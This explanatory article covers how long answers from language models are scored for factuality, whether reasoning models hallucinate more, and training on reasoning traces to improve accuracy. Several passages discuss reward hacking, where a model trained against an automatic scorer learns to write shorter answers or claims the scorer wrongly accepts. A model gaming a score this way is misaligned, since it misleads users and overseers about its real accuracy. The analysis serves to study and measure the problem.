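# Training on reasoning traces to improve the factual accuracy of long answers, and the role of self-verification

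## What is long-form factuality, and how is it scored?

Long-form factuality is the extent to which the statements in an answer of several paragraphs are true. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers of that length on almost any subject, but they often mix invented details, called hallucinations, with correct ones. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This has helped a great deal in mathematics and programming, and researchers have begun to ask whether a model can also learn to use it to get its facts right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

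Their appendix contains a typical faulty answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" and the model wrote about a page on the New York hospital. It correctly described Bellevue as one of the oldest continuously operating hospitals in the United States, with a very busy emergency department, but invented a figure of 170,000 visits a year. It was right that Bellevue has a long history of psychiatric care, but it made up the year the psychiatric ward opened and the name of the founder. It also gave the correct birth and death years of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine but wrongly listed him as a psychiatrist at Bellevue.

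A long answer can't be scored as simply right or wrong, and even a single sentence can be too large a unit to score. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

Mathematics and computer code are easier to grade because a program can compare a final number with a stored solution, or run the code. The Bellevue question has no single solution to store, because thousands of good answers exist, each with a different selection of facts. A wrong detail may also appear anywhere in the text. People can check answers by hand, but training a model requires scores for many thousands of them, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography to check short biographies with 26 to 41 facts each on average.

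### The training methods in plain words

A *reasoning trace*, also called a long chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write a long trace. The *starting model* is the model before factuality training. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, it is the Llama model that wrote the Bellevue answer.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers adjust the model to make it more likely to reproduce a set of example texts. Each example here consists of a question, a reasoning trace and an accurate answer. If a stronger model wrote the examples, this is called *distillation*. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of responses to the same question and makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually uses pairs collected beforehand.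 In *online reinforcement learning*, the model writes new responses throughout training, a program scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

All three methods need a way to tell which answers are more accurate, whether to pick the examples, rank the pairs or reward the new responses. An automatic scorer usually does this, so its mistakes affect both the training and the final evaluation. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model learns to score higher without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

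In *self-verification*, a model checks its own statements without any outside source. After training, the Llama model wrote "Let me check the exact location" in its trace on Bellevue, followed by a street address. It had no search engine, so it could use only what it had retained from training.

### How an automatic scorer works

The common scorers follow the same procedure. A language model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that someone could check one at a time. For example, the sentence about the emergency department in the Bellevue answer contains two claims: that the department is one of the busiest in the country, and that it receives over 170,000 visits a year. A search step then fetches evidence for each claim, and a judge model decides whether the evidence supports it. Finally, the scorer counts the verdicts. Scorers differ mainly in what they extract and where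 they search.

FActScore, the earliest of the three most widely used methods, extracts every "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information, and checks it against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues built it for biographies, where nearly every sentence states something checkable and the person's own Wikipedia page covers much of it. It works less well on other kinds of text. It does not resolve pronouns, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits" without naming the person. It also extracts opinions, analogies and hypothetical examples, and lowers the model's score because no source confirms them.

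Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to cover other subjects. It uses FActScore's extraction step, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims that a model judges irrelevant to the question, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticised SAFE for still extracting material that nobody can check and for sometimes splitting sentences into too many claims. From one sentence about a museum, it produced "Longwood House is a place" and three overlapping claims about the same building. When they ran SAFE's relevance check on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

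Song and colleagues' scorer, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable* claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence together with its neighbours so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then enters each claim as a Google query and gives the judge model up to ten results, with their titles and short snippets. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments, although Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. VeriScore is still used, with newer models; *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it on GPT-5. Chen and colleagues also evaluate with it, and built a faster version for use during training.

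VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. It counts all other claims as unsupported, including those the results don't mention. When annotators labelled 320 claims, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Many of the inconclusive claims may be true. Chen and colleagues treat a rise in the supported share as an equal fall in the "hallucination rate", so that rate includes both false claims and claims that ten search snippets did not confirm.

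### Precision, detail level and win rate

A scorer extracts T claims from an answer, and the evidence supports F of them. *Factual precision* is F/T, the share of claims that are supported, and *detail level* is F.

Suppose two models answer the same question. The first makes 14 claims, 12 of them supported, and the second makes 40, 30 of them supported. Precision is 86% for the first answer and 75% for the second, so ranking by precision alone puts the first answer ahead. The second gives the reader 18 more supported claims but also 8 more unsupported ones, so which answer is better depends on what the reader wants it for. Precision is higher for the shorter answer whenever the longer one adds claims that are less reliable than the rest, and additional claims usually are. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly worse in the later part of an answer in all three systems they studied.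 A model can therefore raise its precision by stopping early, without knowing anything more, and an answer consisting of a single correct fact scores 100%.

Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the answer includes. Computing recall requires a list of those facts, and for an open question nobody can write one that others would accept. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision and describes how she lost her place in the line of succession, but omits how she regained it and became queen. Counting supported claims does not detect this omission, though a reader would notice it.

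SAFE and VeriScore replace the missing list with a constant, K, the number of supported claims that counts as enough. Recall becomes F/K, where F is the number of supported claims in the answer. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE bases K on the answer lengths that people prefer. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 30 supported claims would then have a recall of 30/26, or 1.15, even though recall should not exceed 1. This can happen because K is a median, which a detailed answer easily exceeds. VeriScore therefore caps recall at 1, so it gives a biography no credit for supported claims beyond the 26th.

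The choice of K can also determine which answer scores higher. VeriScore combines precision and capped recall into F1@K using a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With K at 26, the answer with 12 of 14 claims supported scores 60% and the one with 30 of 40 scores 86%. With K at 11, the median for questions from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations, the first answer scores 92%, above the second answer's 86%. *HalluLens* reports a similar effect from published results. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. Papers also calculate the median differently, since *Only Say What You Know* takes it over supported claims and VeriScore over all extracted claims. Chen and colleagues drop recall for reasons like these and report the count F directly,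 which is the sounder choice, though a count alone does not show how much detail the question called for.

Precision and detail level don't measure whether the claims are relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could do well on both by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in answer to every question, so they add a *win rate*. A judge model, GPT-4o in their evaluation, compares the trained model's answer with the starting model's answer to the same question and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, so at 50% the two models win equally often. It reflects the judge's assessment of how helpful and relevant the answers are, made without looking up any facts.

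### How reliable the scorers are

Extraction is the least troublesome step if the standard is faithfulness to the original answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But faithful claims can still differ in number, which changes T, because one extractor splits a sentence into two claims where another splits it into five.

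Verdicts on claims are more difficult, and people don't always agree on them. In the biography study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system had written the text. Of 50 claims that three annotators judged for VeriScore, all three agreed on 82% (Fleiss kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73). The best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score, but only for a model's average, in which a wrongly accepted claim cancels a wrongly rejected one. Min and colleagues say the estimator is less dependable on single claims. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its errors were accepting facts that annotators had marked as unsupported.

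*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this type of error directly. The paper introduces a scorer, also called EAVer, which is a model trained to group related claims, search only where it is unsure, and reuse evidence from one claim to the next. It compares this scorer with older ones, most of them running on GPT-4.1, on two collections of labelled answers. The table includes VeriFastScore, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as extracting and judging all claims in roughly one pass of a small fine-tuned model.

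| Scorer | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed as supported, VeriFastScore test set | Unsupported claims passed as supported, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

FaStFact-Bench is the better guide because human annotators labelled its claims. On this benchmark, VeriScore accepted half of the claims it should have rejected, and even EAVer accepted more than a third. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% without search, fewer than VeriScore did with Google search. The developers of one of the competing scorers reported these rates. The rates also cover only claims whose wording roughly matched a claim on the annotators' list, and VeriScore's lists overlapped poorly with the annotators' lists on this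 benchmark.

The other column uses data from *VeriFastScore* (2025), which reports that its labels come from VeriScore itself. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore on GPT-4.1, it accepted over half of the claims that an earlier VeriScore run had marked as unsupported. So "VeriScore precision" may mean rather different things in two papers.

Comparisons can still be useful despite errors of this size. A scorer that accepts every supported claim and half of the unsupported ones would count 35 supported claims in the answer that has 30 of 40, and 13 in the answer that has 12 of 14. Their measured precision would be 88% and 93% instead of 75% and 86%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right and the gap is smaller, so a constant error of this kind would understate an improvement. The greater risk is that training changes the error rate by teaching a model to write the sort of claim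 that the scorer wrongly accepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have fitted the model to the quirks of VeriScore. They used different models for the training score and the final evaluation to reduce that risk, but did not have humans check the results because of the cost.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained one starting model with five published factuality methods and found that the source of evidence, the value of K and the choice of judge model each changed the results more than any of the training methods did. An earlier paper, *FactAlign* (2024), seems to conflict with this. It replaced Google with Wikipedia inside SAFE and found that the counts of supported claims hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions (0.82 for unsupported claims). But a high correlation only means that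 answers with many supported claims under one source also tend to have many under the other. The average can still shift by several points, which is enough to hide a small training effect.

Amatya and colleagues also computed VeriScore precision after removing claims irrelevant to the question, and it fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. SAFE's relevance check was meant to catch such claims, but VeriScore omits the check because it discarded too many good claims. Without a win rate or another test of relevance, a precision gain of less than about 15 points could therefore come largely from true but irrelevant claims.

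## Do models trained to reason make more factual errors?

Among models released up to spring 2025, reasoning models made more unsupported claims in long answers than comparable models without reasoning training, but several answered short factual questions more accurately. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed both patterns. Newer models have since replaced these, but the comparisons still help narrow down the causes.

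### Long answers

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. They paired R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. All four models answered six sets of questions that call for detailed answers, including biographies, real users' requests and two sets chosen for their difficulty. The researchers then scored the answers with VeriScore.

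| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | All claims per answer (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 42 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 70 |

These figures are averages over the six sets, but the reasoning models had lower precision on every set. R1's precision was 7.5 to 12.8 percentage points below V3's, and QwQ's was 8.7 to 16.9 points below Qwen 2.5's.

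The last column is a rough estimate, made by dividing supported claims by precision on each set and averaging the results. For the Llama model from the Bellevue example, the same calculation gives 51 claims, while the actual average is 46. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is therefore too small to mean much, but QwQ clearly made far more claims than Qwen 2.5, and most of the additional ones were unsupported. Precision tends to fall in the later parts of an answer, so QwQ's length may explain some of its drop in precision. R1 made about as many claims as V3 but got fewer of them right, so length is a poor explanation for its drop. GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the answers of both reasoning models more often than not.

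Two features of the test limit what it can show about reasoning. VeriScore counts unconfirmed claims as unsupported, so R1 would lose precision merely by mentioning more obscure details than V3. The comparison also reflects everything else DeepSeek did differently when it developed the two models from the same base model, V3-Base.

### Short questions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested twelve reasoning models on two sets of short factual questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, chosen because GPT-4 answered them badly. TriviaQA is easier, and its validation set has 17,944 questions. The models answered without a search engine or documents. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, because text matching would reject a correct answer that used a different name, such as "Brunei" when the stored answer is "Abode of Peace".

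Yao and colleagues grouped the models by training method. Some developers began with a "cold start", which is supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, and then used online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Others used only reinforcement learning or only distillation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

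| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, chat version | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Itself, with reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, chat version | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
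| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
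| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with the full sequence improved on both sets. Reinforcement learning alone lowered five of six scores, one of them by almost 30 points. Distillation raised some scores and lowered others, but the average across the two sets fell for all five models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is closely related to Chen and colleagues' starting model, dropped the most.

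The design can't establish that the full sequence protects a model's grasp of facts or that the shortcuts damage it, because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models themselves, and the models differ in size, data and developer as well as in training route. The comparison models differ too. Yao and colleagues compared three of the four models with the full sequence to a chat version or to the same model with reasoning switched off. They compared the other eight models to what the paper labels as base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, and gave the base models three worked examples to show them the format. Qwen3-32B improved relative to itself without reasoning, while Qwen3-14B got slightly worse relative to its base model, so the different results could come from the different comparisons. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the only model with the full sequence that was compared to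 a base model, improved by only 0.6 and 2.7 points. Qwen3-32B was also both one of the models tested and the judge.

Later summaries disagree about the full sequence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares authors with Yao and colleagues' paper, treats the question as open. It cites a 2025 paper by Li and Ng, who proposed the factuality-aware training method FSPO and found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after a cold start. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yao and colleagues consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, but the first four rows of the table contradict that.

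The comparison of Qwen3-32B with itself is the cleanest of the twelve because both modes use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that, to turn reasoning off in such a model, the prompt template inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model goes straight to its answer. The gains of 0.9 and 4.0 points therefore come from writing a trace before answering. They don't show whether reasoning training made both modes better or worse at recalling facts by changing the weights.

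### Loops, mismatched answers and poor calibration

Yao and colleagues looked for faults in the traces that might explain the wrong answers. In *flaw repetition*, the model keeps restating the same mistaken idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero did this when asked what a character in the TV series *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It repeated variants of one invented line and never gave an answer. In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. When asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model hesitantly settled in its trace on Freddie Keppard, whom the paper lists as the correct answer, but then gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

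Qwen3-32B searched the wrong answers of one model from each training route for these faults. On TriviaQA, it found flaw repetition in 5.8% of the wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training sequence, 14.7% of those from DeepMath-Zero and 17.9% of those from the distilled model. Mismatches were rarer, at 1.0%, 4.3% and 1.7% respectively. The paper gives the distilled model's size inconsistently.

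These faults don't explain most of the errors. DeepMath-Zero answered 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrongly, so the faults, found in 14.7% and 4.3% of those errors, affected about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these correctly, the faults would account for only 12 of the 20 points it lost. A loop that ends without an answer also counts as an error here, although the user receives no false statement.

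Third, they measured *calibration*, how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most frequent answer. If it appeared seven times, the model's confidence was 70%. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of such answers are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.12 means an average gap of 12 percentage points.

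This error was slightly lower in GLM-4-Z1-32B (0.12) than in its base model (0.146). It rose by 0.015 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero. It rose most in Qwen3-14B, by 0.073, even though that model's accuracy on TriviaQA increased from 60.6% to 62.3%. A model can evidently answer more questions correctly while its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of which answers are right. This matters for any method that uses agreement between repeated answers to decide what a model knows.

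Yao and colleagues also report that the damage extends to the model's internal states. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those states whether the model would answer correctly, and it was less accurate on models with only one stage of training. But nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. A probe that labelled every answer correct would score about the same, so these figures are not evidence that the models lost information about their own uncertainty.

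### Why R1 could be better on short questions and worse in long answers

Both papers compared R1 with V3, so the choice of comparison model does not explain the conflict. The difference in what the two tests count may explain part of it. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and did not separate false answers from refusals. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions, gets 24 right and 16 wrong, and declines the rest. Another answers 90 and gets 28 right and 62 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy, 28% compared with 24%, but gives almost four times as many false answers. It would score lower on factual precision, which counts only the claims that a model makes.

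Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning has this effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it reasoned longer, largely because it attempted more questions. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain. Neither finding concerns R1, and testing the explanation would require counting R1's and V3's refusals.

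A second explanation, with firmer evidence for the short questions, is that reasoning helps models recall facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that even when the answer is a single fact, with nothing to work out, reasoning lets models produce correct answers that they almost never reach directly. One reason they give is that a model retrieves related facts as it writes, and these help it reach the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished facts that a model has stored from those it has not. In models that think by default, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not state directly. For facts it had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest, which fits R1's gain on the hard questions in SimpleQA.

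The same process can also cause errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that an invented fact in the trace makes a false final answer more likely, and that they could raise accuracy by favouring traces without invented facts. For a short question, the model can use the whole trace to find one fact. R1's long answers contain dozens of claims, so the trace can cover only some of them in any depth, and there are many more chances for an invented fact to appear and lead to other errors. This would reconcile the two results for R1, but Gekhman and colleagues tested the mechanism on short questions, and nobody has shown that it lowers R1's precision in long answers.

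Chen and colleagues suggest a different cause, which they did not test: developers aimed reinforcement learning mainly at mathematics and code, and neglected factuality. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) provides indirect support. It tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and a similar set, Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models don't need this instruction for mathematics, but they did not do their best reasoning about stored facts without it. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach them to do so. Reasoning that works well for mathematics therefore does not automatically suit recall. However, the focus on mathematics and code can't fully explain R1's results, because the same training accompanied a gain on short questions.

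Training might also have erased facts. To examine this, Yao and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved from those of its base model. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had moved almost 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet it gained accuracy on both sets of questions, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The amount of change therefore predicts the loss of accuracy poorly. Forgetting remains possible, since a small change in the wrong place could cut off access to many facts.

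### Whether more thinking helps

If reasoning itself caused or prevented factual errors, they should become steadily more or less common as traces get longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found neither trend when it varied the amount of thinking in 14 reasoning models that had to answer from memory. For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce hallucination. Some longer traces added errors because the model made up details to support an answer it was already likely to give.

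Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models near the limits of their knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of text with over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Any information that a model gives about such a thing is false, so a judge model only has to decide whether the answer abstains and needs no evidence from a search engine. The results should also be informative about obscure but real subjects, because models' abstention rates on invented and rare concepts were strongly correlated, at 0.755.

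GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with adjustable effort, made up information less often when it reasoned more. It did so in 49% of its answers at low effort and 36% at medium effort, averaged over the four types of question and two types of name for which Jung and Gonen give results. The phrasing of the question mattered even more. At low effort, the model treated an invented term as real only 4% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 73% of the time when the question assumed it existed by asking where someone had discovered it.

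The improvement with effort is less certain than it looks, because many traces at medium effort hit the length limit and Jung and Gonen left out the unfinished responses. If difficult cases were more likely to be cut off, leaving them out would make the model's measured error rate too low.

Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than for their other finding. On the same average, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave made-up information in 47% of its answers, compared with 8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model from the family R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was built on. But the two differ greatly in size, and the largest ordinary models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in this test. The test included no matched version without reasoning for any of the reasoning models. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the worst score,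 71%. Jung and Gonen list Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 23%, separately from the reasoning models, although Gemini 2.5 models think by default according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Low scores can also reflect general caution, since the models that abstained most often on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones too.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without thinking, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The questions concern small simulated worlds on a grid, chess positions, and records of commands typed into a computer. The prompt supplies the material, so an error means the model misread it or reasoned badly from it. The test does not measure recall of real-world facts, so its results apply to biographies or encyclopaedic answers only by analogy.

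In the grid worlds, thinking raised the overall error rate only slightly, from 5.9% to 6.4% for Opus and from 7.2% to 7.7% for Sonnet. For Opus, it reduced mistakes about what was directly visible from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased mistakes about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Sonnet showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate states when it has to simulate events.

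The overall result was the opposite in chess, where thinking cut Sonnet's error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% and GPT-5.5's from 48.3% to 0.3%. Part of this gain may come from having more room to work through a sequence of moves, because by default models had 256 tokens for the answer and another 16,000 for thinking.

GPT-5.5's accuracy on the computer records rose from 86.4% to 94.9% when it could reason, but did not improve steadily with further increases in effort. It had particular trouble with questions that the record could not settle, where the correct response was that it couldn't tell. It did worse on these at low, medium and very high effort than with no reasoning, and did best at high effort. Sonnet 4.6 improved on every type of question about the records, including these, as its thinking increased.

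## How is fine-tuning on reasoning traces used to improve factuality?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on traces in which a model retrieves information about a subject from memory and selects the details that are safe to include. They generated the traces with the same Llama model and used VeriScore to select which ones to train on. Yao and colleagues tested distilled models, which had been trained on traces from a stronger model. On average, these models answered short factual questions less accurately than their comparison models.

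### Questions, samples and selection

The method starts with questions that call for facts. Chen and colleagues first asked a language model to pick such questions out of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but it sorted them unreliably and let through many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 Maverick, a larger Meta model, write new questions. Its prompt included four WildChat requests, as examples of what people really ask, and two questions from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. LongFact is also one of the six evaluation sets, but these two questions came from a part not used for testing.

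Llama 4 produced 7,000 questions, of which 3,000 were used for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for the later stages. The eight published examples include questions about how OLED and QLED screens differ and how credit card interest is calculated. None is about a particular person, place or event.

The starting model then wrote ten responses to each of the 3,000 questions, each with a trace and an answer. Its prompt contained two hand-written examples and an instruction to watch for errors in dates, names and numbers. VeriScore scored the factual precision of all ten responses, and the highest-scoring one became the training target. Training made one pass through these examples, in about 94 updates if each used 32 examples.

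Chen and colleagues don't print a formula for this stage. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, give the standard one, which for a target text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the target, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens have the largest effect on the weights.

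This formula measures only how well the model reproduces the target tokens, whether they form a correct date, an invented date or the words "let me double-check". Any improvement in accuracy therefore has to come from the choice of target texts.

### What the two example traces demonstrate

One example is about the Haymarket Riot, an 1886 labour rally in Chicago where someone threw a bomb at the police. The other is about Pech Merle, a French cave with prehistoric paintings. Each trace states the main facts from memory, then goes back over the details most likely to be wrong.

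The traces mostly demonstrate what to do with a doubtful detail. The Haymarket trace leaves unresolved whether two or six people died at a protest the day before the rally, and uses only the phrase "multiple casualties". It omits the rally's start time and includes a note that attendance estimates vary. The Pech Merle trace drops the names of the cave's discoverers and the age of its footprints, and removes bison from the list of painted animals. In both traces, re-examined details are kept, made vaguer or removed, but no wrong detail is replaced with a right one.

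The examples model this behaviour imperfectly. The Pech Merle trace contains a note that the cave might belong to a UNESCO listing and should be described that way only if it does. The answer then includes the cave in the Vézère valley listing, which is wrong because the cave is in a different valley and is not one of the listed sites. The answer also gives a limit of 700 visitors a day, which does not appear in the trace.

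### Higher precision, fewer supported claims

Fine-tuning raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. It also reduced the average detail level from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5, while the win rate was close to even, at 51.0%. (The published starting figure of 23.5 is slightly too low, because the six values in the table average 24.1.)

| Question set | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
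|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 75.1 | 36.8 → 26.2 | 55.7 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 62.1 | 30.7 → 18.5 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 70.1 | 30.7 → 22.9 | 43.1 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 36.5 | 10.3 → 8.9 | 56.5 |
| FACTORY, hard questions | 22.2 → 26.6 | 7.8 → 7.1 | 54.9 |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3 → 65.1 | 28.3 → 21.3 | 47.0 |

After training, the model made fewer supported claims on every set, but precision rose because it dropped even more unsupported ones. By the same rough estimate used for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the average answer went from 51 claims to 30, losing about 7 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones. The trade-off was much better in biographies, which lost about 14 unsupported claims but fewer than 2 supported ones.

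The answers are probably shorter partly because the example traces show a model leaving things out. Selecting responses by precision probably also shortens them, because it favours responses that stop before the later, less reliable claims.

Chance also favours short responses. Suppose every claim has a 50% chance of being supported, whatever the response's length, and that five of the ten responses contain 10 claims and five contain 40. Precision varies more among the short responses, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in forty. The best of the five short responses would average about 68% and the best of the five long ones about 59%. Choosing the most precise response would therefore usually mean choosing a short one, even though its claims were no more reliable. Repeating this selection over 3,000 questions trains the model to write shorter responses.

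This is how the method could shorten answers, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much it contributed. To do so, they would have had to compare their model with one fine-tuned on a response chosen at random from the ten. They also did not report how the starting model performs when given the two example traces without fine-tuning, so the prompt alone might account for part of the gain.

### Teacher traces guided by a knowledge graph

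Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas took reasoning traces from stronger models and tried to make them more accurate before training a student model on them. They call this method fs1, short for "factual simple test-time scaling". Their 3,519 training questions come from ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset whose questions usually require combining several facts, such as identifying a country by its currency and then naming its president in a given year.

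They put each question to two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and kept 3,434 traces that ended in the correct answer. They then asked the questions again with a hint from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as triples such as "Seychelles, continent, Africa". The hint was a path of triples linking something in the question to the correct answer, and they preferred the shortest path available. With the hint, the teachers' accuracy rose from 49% to 65%, according to a judge model, and they produced 3,886 usable traces.

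Because each path ends at the correct answer, the hint includes that answer, so the higher score doesn't show that the teachers reasoned better. In one published trace, QwQ had to name the region of the country that used the Ottoman lira. Its hint stated that a man born in Istanbul had worked in the Near East. QwQ considers Turkey, notes that the clues point to the Near East, and concludes that this must be "the intended answer". A student trained on such a trace gets no hint at test time.

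The plain traces have a different weakness, because filtering them by the final answer does not check the steps that lead to it. One apparently garbled question is about which Eastern European worshippers attend a cathedral in Sri Lanka. QwQ generates speculation about expatriates and trick questions before answering "Roman Catholics", and the trace passes the filter because that answer is correct.

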